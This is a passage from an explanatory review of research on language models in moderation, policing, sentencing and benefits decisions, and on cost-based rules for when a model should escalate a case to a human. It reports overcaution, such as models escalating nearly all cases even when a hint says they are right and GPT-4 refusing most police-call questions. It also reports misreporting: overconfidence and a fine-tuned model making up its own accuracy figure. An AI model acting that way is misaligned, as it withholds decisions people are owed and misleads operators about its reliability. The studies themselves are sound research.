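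GPT-5.6 Terra did worst on Egyptian Arabic, with a macro-F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.78 for Saudi and 0.84 for Moroccan. The model may be weaker in that dialect, or the Egyptian speakers may have used a stricter standard for calling a comment sexist, since they did so least often. Each dialect had its own judges, so the study can't separate these explanations.

The three speakers disagreed on about 31% of the test comments. These seem like the comments to escalate, but the model couldn't reliably identify them. When the researchers asked it to predict how the speakers' votes would split, its AUC for picking out disputed comments was between 0.54 and 0.62. A simple program that looked only at which words appeared scored 0.59 to 0.60. A platform that relied on this model to escalate disputed comments would send many clear ones to reviewers and decide many disputed ones without human review.

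#### Different systems, different rules

The worry about monoculture in hiring was that many employers might make the same mistake, whereas moderation systems can give different results for the same content. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems and found systematic differences in what they classified as harmful. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group, while others gave more weight to the positive message.

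PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies new study reveals* reports that the detectors agreed most about attacks based on race, gender or sexual orientation, and least about attacks based on education, social class or interests. A platform could therefore change what its users may say by switching vendors, without rewriting its rules.

### Policing

Police forces could use language models to sort tips, summarise reports or look for suspicious behaviour in camera footage. These tasks differ from hiring because the person hasn't applied for anything and may not know that a model has assessed her. If the model wrongly flags someone who is delivering a parcel, the police can end up sending armed officers to her.

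Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet still frames from 928 Amazon Ring doorbell videos recorded around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. Human annotators had found a theft or attempted break-in in 39% of the videos. For each video, the researchers asked the models whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police, repeating each question three times.

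None of Gemini's responses stated that a crime was happening, and only about 12% of Claude's did. Yet both models recommended calling the police about 45% of the time. GPT-4 refused to answer whether to call the police in 81% of cases and recommended a call in 20% of the rest.

| Model | Recommended calling the police when annotators saw no crime |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, excluding refusals | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 38.5% |
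| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.0% |

In one video, a man waited at a door, apparently reading papers. GPT-4 said that there was no crime but recommended calling the police because he might be stealing mail. An operator could therefore get very different results depending on whether it asked if there was a crime or if the police should be called. There is no agreed right answer about when to call the police, and a careful resident might report someone before a crime takes place. Still, Claude's recommendations barely depended on whether there was a crime. In neighbourhoods where most residents weren't White, it recommended a call for 45.4% of videos with a crime and 45.1% of those without one.

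The evidence of racial bias is mixed. The models weren't more likely to recommend police action against people with darker skin. After the researchers accounted for the activity, the time of day and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended fewer calls in Whiter neighbourhoods, although they weren't told where the videos came from. But the GPT-4 result rests on only 257 videos because of its refusals. When there was a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in mostly White neighbourhoods (65%) than elsewhere (52%). GPT-4 also refused more often in neighbourhoods with fewer White residents, so an operator can't assume that a model's refusals affect all groups equally.

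#### Dialect in the courtroom

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, studied an even more serious decision, whether to convict a defendant. They gave language models no evidence except tweets in African American English or standard American English, presented as the defendant's words. For example, one version contained "they be feelin too real" and the other "they feel too real". The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to words such as "convicted" and "acquitted".

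The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of the cases with African American English and 62.1% of those with standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured a death sentence in 27.7% of the African American English cases and 22.8% of the standard English ones. These figures don't predict real sentences, because no court would decide a case on a single tweet, but they show that dialect alone could influence a judgement about guilt.

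The researchers also found that training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common safety method, made its statements about African Americans more positive but had no clear effect on the traits it associated with the dialect. An auditor who only checked the model's statements about African Americans would have missed the bias.

#### What newer models do

The models in both of these studies are now obsolete, and there is little evidence about their successors. Newer models still seem to associate African American English with bad character. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested models from ten institutions and found that the dialect raised the probability of words such as "shady" and "aggressive". Törnberg's finding that all 19 models rated the dialect as angrier also supports this. But neither study asked a model to decide anything about a suspect,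 and an association with "shady" may or may not change such a decision.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the police-call test on current models. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of known weaknesses, still uses the 2024 result as its example. Today's models are much better at interpreting images, so they may recognise more of the crimes, but it is unknown whether they would recommend fewer unnecessary calls.

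#### Why flags are hard to check

Jain and colleagues could count both false alarms and missed crimes because annotators had watched every video. A police force usually investigates only the videos a model flags. Suppose a model reviews 10,000 videos and flags 500, and officers confirm a crime in 100 of the flagged videos. The officers know that 20% of the flags were correct, but not how many crimes the model missed in the other 9,500 videos.

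| | If it missed 25 crimes | If it missed 900 crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that were correct | 20% | 20% |
| Share of crimes caught | 80% | 10% |

The police would have the same records in both cases. They could tell the cases apart by checking a random sample of the unflagged videos. In a sample of 400, they would expect to find about one crime in the first case and 38 in the second.

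Without such checks, a system can also create evidence that seems to justify its own bias. For example, two districts might each have 1,000 residents, 5% of whom have committed an offence. If officers investigate 400 randomly chosen people in one district and 100 in the other, they will find about 20 offenders in the first and five in the second. A model trained on those records could estimate that the first district has four times as much crime and assign even more officers there. Jain and colleagues cite research finding that predictive policing systems have contributed to excessive policing of poor and minority neighbourhoods.

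Random checks also do harm, mostly to people who have done nothing wrong. Rewatching an unflagged video does almost no harm beyond the loss of privacy. Asking a random sample of benefit claimants for extra documents is a burden, but perhaps a tolerable one if payments continue in the meantime. Stopping people at random in the street is much harder to justify, so the errors that do the most harm may also be the hardest to measure.

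## A cost-based rule for when to escalate

An operator that wants a model to decide some cases and escalate the rest has to choose which ones to escalate. The standard starting point is C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, Chow worked out when such a machine should refuse to name a character because the risk of a mistake was too high. Researchers still call this the reject option. The term means that the machine declines to decide a case, not that an applicant is rejected.

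### The basic threshold

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right about a case. A wrong decision costs c_w, a human review costs c_l, and a right decision costs nothing. If reviewers are always right, the average costs are:

deciding: (1 − *p*) × c_w

escalating: c_l

The model should decide when the first cost is lower than the second:

(1 − *p*) × c_w < c_l

*p* > 1 − c_l / c_w

If a mistake costs $160 and a review costs $40, the confidence threshold is 1 − 40/160, or 75%. At 80% confidence, letting the model decide costs $32 on average, which is cheaper than a review. At 70% it costs $48, so the case should go to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, as long as the model's confidence is well calibrated.

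Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| A mistake costs as much as | Escalate below |
|---|---|
| 2 reviews | 50% |
| 4 reviews | 75% |
| 10 reviews | 90% |
| 50 reviews | 98% |

On a yes-or-no question, a model's preferred answer is at least 50% likely to be right by the model's own estimate, so the model should never escalate if a mistake costs less than two reviews. For this reason, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers only review costs below half the cost of a mistake.

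Poor calibration wastes money whether a model overstates or understates its chance of being right. Suppose a model overstates it by 10 percentage points. It will report 80% on 100 cases where the true figure is 70%, and decide them all. Its 30 mistakes cost $4,800, while reviewing the cases would have cost $4,000. A model that understates its chance by 10 points will report 70% on 100 cases where the true figure is 80%, and escalate them all. The reviews cost $4,000, while its 20 mistakes would have cost $3,200.

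An operator can correct for a known, constant bias by moving the threshold by the same amount, but no single adjustment will work if the bias differs from one kind of case to another, as GPT-5-mini's did. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), also warns against applying the rule to confidence scores estimated from data, as nearly all are in practice. A safer method is to start with the formula's threshold, try several others on past cases with known answers, and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

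### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose reviewers get a share *h* of the escalated cases wrong, and their mistakes cost as much as the model's. Escalating now costs c_l + *h* × c_w, so the model should decide when:

(1 − *p*) × c_w < c_l + *h* × c_w

*p* > 1 − *h* − c_l / c_w

An operator that assumes its reviewers are perfect will escalate too often. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time and a mistake still costs as much as four reviews, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. If they are wrong 25% of the time, it falls to 50%, and the operator is better off never asking them yes-or-no questions.

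If reviews were free, the threshold would be the reviewer's accuracy, 1 − *h*, and each case would go to the model or the reviewer, whichever was more likely to be right. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove a more general version in which the reviewer's chance of being right can differ from case to case.

The operator has to measure *h* on the cases the model escalates, because these aren't typical. A recruiter may be right about 95% of all applications but only 80% of the unclear ones the model escalates. But she may do better than expected on them, because she can phone the applicant.

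The mix of escalated cases can also affect *h*. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth. Some people saw equal numbers of each type, while others saw sets in which 90% of the images were of one type. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies in balanced sets, but only 62% when smooth galaxies made up 90% of the set. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when they were the majority.

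This was surprising because earlier research on airport screening and cancer scans had found that people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants expected a mix of answers and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same one, much as students do when five exam answers in a row are B. The participants were online volunteers who never learned whether they were right, so experienced reviewers might behave differently.

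In practice, though, reviewers are likely to receive lopsided sets of cases. Pesenti and colleagues also trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, on data in which about 3% of the images showed one. When the models escalated roughly 10% of all images, they escalated between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. In a similar test on tweets, making one category rare in the training data raised its share of the escalated tweets from about half to about 90%. A policy of escalating only adverse decisions would give reviewers a lopsided set too.

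The threshold and the reviewers' error rate, *h*, therefore affect each other. If *h* rose from 10% to 20% because of the files the model sent them, the right threshold would drop from 65% to 55%. An operator can't measure this effect before launch by testing its reviewers on a random set of files.

### Different costs for different mistakes

A benefits office would rarely say that all mistakes cost the same. Suppose it puts the cost of wrongly denying a claim at $2,000, the cost of wrongly approving one at $500, and the cost of a review at $40. These figures are invented for illustration, and reviewers are again always right. If *q* is the probability that the claimant is eligible, the average costs are:

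approve: (1 − *q*) × 500

deny: *q* × 2,000

review: 40

Approving is cheaper than reviewing when (1 − *q*) × 500 < 40, which means *q* is above 92%. Denying is cheaper than reviewing when *q* × 2,000 < 40, which means *q* is below 2%. The model should escalate every case in between.

| Probability of eligibility | Cost of approving | Cost of denying | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
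| 97% | $15 | $1,940 | $40 | Approve |
| 60% | $200 | $1,200 | $40 | Review |
| 5% | $475 | $100 | $40 | Review |
| 1% | $495 | $20 | $40 | Deny |

A model should approve a claim when it assigns a 95% probability that the claimant is eligible, but it should send the claim to a person when it assigns a 95% probability that she is ineligible. A single confidence threshold can't produce both decisions.

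Suppose 1,000 claims arrive, of which 600 have a 97% chance of being eligible, 300 have a 70% chance and 100 have a 1% chance. If the model decides every claim itself, choosing whichever of approval or denial costs less on average, the average total cost is $56,000, mostly from wrongly approving claims in the middle group. Having a human review every claim costs $40,000. If the model escalates only the middle group, the average total cost is $23,000.

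Even a small reviewer error rate changes the thresholds considerably. If reviewers get 5% of both eligible and ineligible claims wrong, the cost of a review becomes:

40 + 0.05 × (*q* × 2,000 + (1 − *q*) × 500)

The model should now approve claims with more than about a 76% chance of being eligible, instead of 92%, and deny those with less than about a 3.4% chance. The approval threshold falls so far because reviewers sometimes deny eligible claimants, which is the more expensive mistake. For a claim with an 80% chance of being eligible, approving costs $100 on average and reviewing costs $125, of which $80 comes from wrongful denials by the reviewer. An office that wants to protect claimants would therefore do better to approve this claim than to send it to review.

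### Learning to defer

The formulas so far use one error rate for all reviews. But reviewers are better at some cases than others, and a model may be uncertain about the same cases that the reviewer tends to get wrong. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. Chow's rule would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide even though its confidence is low.

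Madras and colleagues called their solution learning to defer. They trained a model both to answer each case and to decide whether to pass it to a human, and scored it on the whole system's final decisions, including the human's. They also proved that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty to every review, is a special case of learning to defer in which the human does equally well on everything.

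They tested the method on records of whether criminal defendants had reoffended, with a second computer program standing in for a judge. In one version, they reversed 30% of the simulated judge's decisions about younger defendants, which made the judge less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to send the judge more cases involving older defendants and fewer involving younger ones. The best combinations beat both the model and the judge working alone, so a reviewer who is worse than the model on average can still be worth consulting.

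To represent a human with additional information, the researchers told the simulated judge which defendants had gone on to commit a violent offence, which no real judge could know in advance. The result shows that the method can identify where a human does well, but we can infer little about courts from the size of the gain.

Mozannar and Sontag simplified the training by adding "defer" to the model's possible answers. The model gets credit for deferring whenever the human would have been right. They tested this on everyday photographs with a simulated human, based on real people's labels, who was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time. The model kept about half the images and got 99.2% of those right. A more obvious approach is to estimate the model's confidence and the human's separately and pick the higher one. When the researchers had human labels for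 only a small part of the data, that approach scored 95.1%, no better than the human alone.

An operator that rents a commercial language model usually can't retrain it in this way, but it could train a small separate program to predict whether the model or the reviewer is more likely to be right about a case. For that it needs past cases with the model's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer. The correct answers are the hardest to get. If an employer treats its recruiters' past decisions as correct, the recruiters are right by definition, and the program would learn to send them every case.

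### When reviewers run out of time

A fixed price of $40 also assumes that a reviewer is always free. When reviewers are busy, each additional case makes others wait. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this delay to the cost of escalation. If *b* cases are already waiting, the threshold becomes:

1 − M(*b*) / c_w

M(*b*) is the price of the review plus the expected cost of the additional waiting. Suppose no further cases arrive, reviewers finish one case a day, each day of waiting costs $4, and ten cases are in the queue. A new case would wait ten days, adding $40 to the $40 price of the review. If a mistake costs $160, the threshold drops from 75% to 50%. Further arrivals would lower it more, because they would also wait longer. When the queue is full, the model decides every new case.

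This saves money overall, but it makes an applicant's chance of reaching a person depend on how many others applied that week. Two people with identical files could be treated differently for a reason neither could know. An office that considers this unacceptable has to hire more reviewers or let the queue grow.

Saketos and colleagues also account for the fact that the operator learns whether the model was right only when a reviewer checks the case. If early results make the model look better than it is, the operator stops escalating similar cases and never discovers the mistake. Their method therefore starts with a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy and raises it as reviews come in. Under their formula, for a run of 1,000 cases, reviewers would have to find the model right 31 times out of 31 at a given confidence level before the estimate passed 75%. The researchers tested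 the method on mathematics and medical exam questions and assumed that the experts were always right. Decisions about job applicants differ from such questions, and the people reviewing them can be wrong.

Other work from 2026 drops the assumption that reviewers are tireless. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a reviewer's accuracy change with the number of cases already handled, and sets a minimum and maximum workload. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives each person or model a long-run workload limit and learns what each is good at as the work proceeds.

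A reviewer may not need to read the whole file, either. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) propose that a model assess every part of a case and a person check only a few. They looked for parts where the model's assessment left a lot of uncertainty about what a human would think and the human's view helped predict the final outcome. If a model always scores one part too generously but still puts the cases in the right order, a person doesn't need to check that part, because the operator can subtract the error.

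They tried this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and divided each review into ten aspects such as originality and clarity. Using human judgements on three aspects and the model's on all ten, they predicted the papers' average review scores almost as accurately as with human judgements on all ten, with average errors differing by no more than 0.013 points. But a language model derived the human judgements from the published reviews, rather than reviewers answering separate questions, and Tan and colleagues say this probably makes the results look better than they would be in use. For the engineer whose résumé doesn't mention SQL, the equivalent would be to ask a recruiter one question about her database experience instead of sending the whole application.

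### How one threshold can widen gaps between groups

Applying the same threshold to everyone works well only if the model's confidence predicts its mistakes equally well in every group, and often it doesn't. The invented figures below show three groups of 1,000 people. In each group, the model decides the 600 cases it is confident about and escalates the other 400 to reviewers who are always right.

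| | Accuracy if the model decides everyone | Accuracy on the 600 it decides | Wrong decisions without review | Wrong decisions with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 98% | 200 | 12 |
| Group B | 70% | 75% | 300 | 150 |
| Group C | 40% | 35% | 600 | 390 |

In group A, the model is unsure about nearly all the people it would get wrong, so reviewers catch those mistakes. In group B, the model is confident when it makes half its mistakes, and reviewers never see those cases. The accuracy gap between the two groups grows from 10 points to 23. In group C, the model is wrong more often when it is confident than when it is unsure.

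Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found both patterns in real data (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). They tested models on five datasets, which covered photographs, X-rays, online comments and pairs of sentences. As they gradually raised the threshold, average accuracy improved on all five. On the sentence pairs, when the model went from deciding every case to deciding half, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group it handled worst and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the model usually did worst on blond men. It classified fewer than half of them correctly to begin with, and its accuracy on them fell further as the threshold rose.

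The cause was usually a shortcut in the training data. One of the models detected fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It then confidently misses patients who have fluid but no drain, because the sign it relies on is absent. These patients most need a diagnosis, since nobody has treated them yet.

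Jones and colleagues also explain mathematically when accuracy will rise or fall. They give each case a margin, which is the model's confidence if it is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. At a threshold τ, the accuracy on the cases the model decides is:

P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average margin is +1, the model is right in 84% of cases when it decides them all, and in 96% of the cases it still decides at a threshold of 1. If the average is −0.5, the same threshold lowers its accuracy from 31% to 18%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, raising the threshold increases accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and reduces it for one that starts below.

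These results concern only the cases the model decides, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. If reviewers are always right, escalating more cases can't increase the number of wrong decisions in any group. In the table above, even group C has 210 fewer wrong decisions. Someone could reasonably prefer that outcome to no review and still object that group A benefited far more from the reviewers' time. If reviewers sometimes make mistakes, escalating more cases could increase the number of wrong decisions in a group.

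Mozannar and Sontag show that a system can be unfair even when its reviewer is fair. They trained a model to detect hateful and offensive tweets. The rates at which it wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English and in other English differed by 23 percentage points. They then added a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet, and let whichever of the two was more confident decide each case. The difference rose to 45 points. This may be because the system escalated doubtful tweets in other English to the reviewer, who cleared them, while the model confidently flagged similar tweets in African American English. When the simulated reviewer was less accurate on other English, the difference fell to 15 points, presumably because the reviewer's bias partly offset the model's.

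Jones and colleagues got better results by training the models to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average error. These models started with similar accuracy across groups, and raising the threshold then helped the worst group almost as fast as it would have if escalations were spread evenly. Small gaps remained on two of the five collections. The method requires a group label for each training example, and an employer that uses someone else's language model can't apply it.

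Setting a different threshold for each group needs no retraining. Madras and colleagues did this by trying 1,000 random combinations and keeping the one with the best balance of accuracy and equal error rates. They also trained models with a penalty for unequal errors. When the simulated judge was heavily biased, those models learned to defer at different rates for the two groups to compensate. In hiring, separate thresholds would mean using an applicant's race or gender to decide whether a person reads her file. That may be illegal, and many employers don't have the information.

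In later experiments by Pesenti and colleagues, models escalated the rare category more often than the common one, whereas the models that Jones and colleagues tested escalated too few of the cases they got wrong. Either result is possible. A model trained on few examples of a category may have low confidence in those cases and send many of them to reviewers, or it may have learned a shortcut that produces wrong answers with high confidence. Neither team tested current language models, so an operator would have to compare accuracy and deferral rates for each group on its own cases.

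### What the rule leaves out

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that their rule treats costs as known and fixed, while real costs may be uncertain or vary by case. A wrongful denial does more harm to a family with no savings than to a family with some. The formula can account for this difference if somebody supplies the figures, but deciding who should supply them is harder.

In the benefits example, the $2,000 cost of a wrongful denial fell mostly on the claimant. Suppose the office counts only its own costs, such as $100 for handling an appeal. The approval threshold stays at 92%, but the model should now deny any claim with less than a 40% chance of being eligible, instead of 2%. Although the model and the reviewers haven't changed, a claimant with a 39% chance of being eligible is now denied without anyone reading her file. Employers have a stronger temptation to count only their own costs,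 because they rarely learn of their wrongful rejections and could honestly record the cost as close to zero.

An office knows its budget and workload, but it also benefits from a low figure. Claimants know best what a denial does to them, and have the opposite incentive. Legislators have the authority to settle the matter, but they are unlikely to revise a number each time the price of a review changes. Leaving the costs unstated doesn't avoid the dispute, because every threshold implies a price. Turning the basic formula round gives:

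c_w / c_l = 1 / (1 − threshold)

An operator that picks a 90% confidence threshold because it sounds careful is treating one mistake as equivalent to ten reviews. If the operator lets the model choose the threshold, it accepts whatever trade-off between mistakes and reviews that threshold implies.

Some obligations can't be reduced to a cost in the formula. If a claimant has a right to be heard before losing her income, she has it whether her chance of being eligible is 50% or 1%. If the formula valued the hearing at $5,000, a large enough saving could outweigh it. The simplest solution is to apply such duties first and use the cost rule for the remaining decisions. Among the 1,000 claims above, a ban on denials without human review would send the 100 weakest claims to a person. The total cost would rise from $23,000 to $25,000, and on average one more eligible claimant would get her money.

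The rule also adds up costs without regard to who bears them. It counts ten wrongful rejections the same whether they fall on ten people or all on one, an equivalence Creel and Hellman dispute. It also assumes that each question has a right answer and that someone should answer it, so it gives no guidance on when a model should decline to answer.

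## How language models behave when they may escalate or refuse

An escalation threshold works only if a model estimates its own accuracy well and sticks to the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families for both, using records of what people had done. The models predicted whether a lender had approved a loan, whether crowd-workers had called a Wikipedia comment toxic, whether a hotel guest had kept a booking, and which of two films a user had rated higher.

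### The threshold each model came with

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case along with a hint, for example, that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It explained its reasoning in one sentence and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The hints came from a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by their features. Their accuracy varied, so the tests measured how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy.

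They fitted a straight line to each model's results and found the accuracy at which the line crossed an escalation rate of 50%. The last column below uses the basic cost formula to convert that accuracy into the number of reviews that one mistake would have to equal for the threshold to make sense.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of a mistake, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
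| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no price is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no price is high enough |

A value over 100% means the line was still above 50% at perfect accuracy, so the model would escalate most cases even with a hint that its prediction was certain to be right. Reviewing such a prediction costs money and prevents no mistakes, so escalating it can't be justified, however bad a mistake would be.

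If each model were right on 75% of an employer's files, GPT-5-nano would send most of them to a recruiter, while GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, would decide most of them itself. Describing each model with one number is a simplification, though, because some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased instead of falling steadily.

### What the models' choices imply about their confidence

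To measure calibration, the researchers removed the hint and counted escalations again. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases both without a hint and with a hint that gave an accuracy of 85%, they took 85% as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Average estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while true average accuracy was between 75% and 80% for every model.

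Mixtral was both the most overconfident model and one of the two most reluctant to act. Correcting only its confidence would make it escalate even more.

The method assumes that models escalate only because they are unsure. If a model also escalates loan applications because lending is a sensitive subject, the method will count that caution as low confidence. This might partly explain why GPT-5-mini seemed so underconfident about loans.

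### Stating the costs, reasoning and training

The researchers then tried to change the thresholds. They told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. A model scored a point when it escalated a case with a stated accuracy below 75% or decided a case with a stated accuracy above 75%, so choosing at random would score about 50%.

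| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason before answering. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because Qwen made better predictions but also escalated less. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, versus 250 in the others. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

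Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by how many times worse a mistake was than a review, and escalated if the result was above 1. The trained model scored 100% in eleven of twelve tests and 98.3% in the other. The tests included the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

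That score measures arithmetic, because the model had learned to find an accuracy figure in the prompt and apply a formula to it. When the researchers removed the figure, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

A made-up accuracy figure does little harm when a mistake costs either slightly more or far more than a human review. If a mistake costs as much as two reviews, the model should decide at any accuracy above 50%, and if it costs as much as 50, the model should escalate at any accuracy below 98%. The exact figure matters when a mistake costs four reviews. If the model invents an accuracy of 80%, it calculates an expected cost of 4 × 0.20 = 0.8 reviews, which is less than the one review needed to escalate, so it decides. If its true accuracy is 70%, the expected cost is 1.2 reviews and it should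 have escalated. At that cost ratio, the model scored only 48% to 68%.

To use this method on résumés, an operator would have to supply a figure for the model's accuracy, for instance by recording how often it had been right about similar ones.

### Where a confidence signal can come from

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own stated confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared it with other signals on tasks such as programming. Among the tenth of answers that each signal ranked as most reliable, 90% were right for stated confidence, 87% for agreement among ten attempts at the same task, and 98% for the study's own method, an estimate based on experience. Stated confidence can therefore help pick out the safest cases, at least where a computer can check the answer.

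Confidence scores are more reliable for some models than for others. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that Jev's scores reliably picked out its more accurate decisions, while Laya's were much less dependable.

Asking the same question many times and counting how often the model gives the same answer takes more computing. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 participants in a graduate course with 50 attempts per question. The questions came from a graduate-level science test and a mathematics competition. Agreement predicted correct answers only weakly, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

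The largest model was the most consistent but no more accurate than the others. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, and its usual answer was wrong on 48% of those. An operator who trusted answers with high agreement would have accepted nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. These models are old and the questions were very hard, so the error rate would probably be lower on ordinary files. But Ding found the same overconfidence in a smaller check of newer Claude models.

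Running a model repeatedly on the same case reveals random variation but not consistent bias. A model that marks down African American English may do so on all 50 attempts, and that perfect agreement would make the biased decision look safe.

Consulting a different model may not solve this, because models from different companies can share mistakes. Ding found that GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. If two screening models both undervalue a foreign degree, their agreement is not evidence of whether the applicant is qualified.

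A second model can also learn to predict the first one's errors. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built one for content moderation. They trained a small statistical model on past cases to estimate whether the moderating model's answer was right. Its inputs were the probabilities the moderating model gave to its possible answers, the moderating model's stated confidence, and whether it had marked the post as inconclusive. The predictor balanced accuracy and cost better than any of the existing signals they compared it with.

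The inconclusive label had two versions, one for missing evidence and one for gaps in the platform's policy. A platform could send posts with missing evidence to a senior reviewer and rewrite its policy to fix the gaps. Letting the moderating model reason step by step raised its confidence but worsened its calibration, so the researchers left the reasoning signals out of their results. Reasoning had helped in the escalation tests, where the prompt stated the costs and the accuracy.

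This approach needs past cases with known answers, and the second model will repeat any bias in them. Bachar and colleagues also set the cost of a mistake as the estimated business a company would lose when customers left over undetected errors. Harm to a user whose post the platform wrongly removed would count only if it drove customers away.

Conformal methods use a model's scores to produce a set of answers that includes the right one at a guaranteed rate. Suppose an operator has 99 past cases with known answers, and in 90 of them the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 30%. For each new case, the operator keeps every answer that the model gives at least 30%. If the model gives "qualified" 85% and "not qualified" 15%, only "qualified" remains and the model decides. If it gives them 60% and 40%, both remain and the case goes to a recruiter. As long as new cases resemble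 the old ones, the remaining answers will include the right one at least 90% of the time.

That guarantee covers all cases together, so the error rate can be higher among the cases the model decides. Suppose 50 out of 100 applications keep both answers and go to a recruiter. Each of those pairs includes the right answer, so all ten permitted misses could fall among the 50 applications the model decides, which would make its error rate 20%. The guarantee could also hold on average while failing for one group of applicants, and it no longer holds if the applicants or the job change.

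### Choosing who gets a kidney

All of these signals depend on a question having a right answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six of their models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of them, and the hint made little difference. The researchers interpreted this as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer.

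Two studies of kidney transplants gave models a different way to avoid choosing between patients. The earlier one, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025), described two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could give the only kidney to either patient or flip a coin. They rarely flipped the coin, and did so much less often than people. Replacing the coin with an option such as "I need more information" made little difference.

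Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also picked a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Similarly, a model might escalate a sensible share of cases but choose the wrong ones.

The second study seems to contradict the first. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The two candidates for a kidney were alike except that one had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. The models chose at random in 82.6% of trials. Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without that history.

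The models held the patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did (4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale). But they considered allocating a kidney on that basis much more unfair than people did, rating the unfairness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. There is no consensus that people are right about this, so the gap isn't necessarily a fault in the models.

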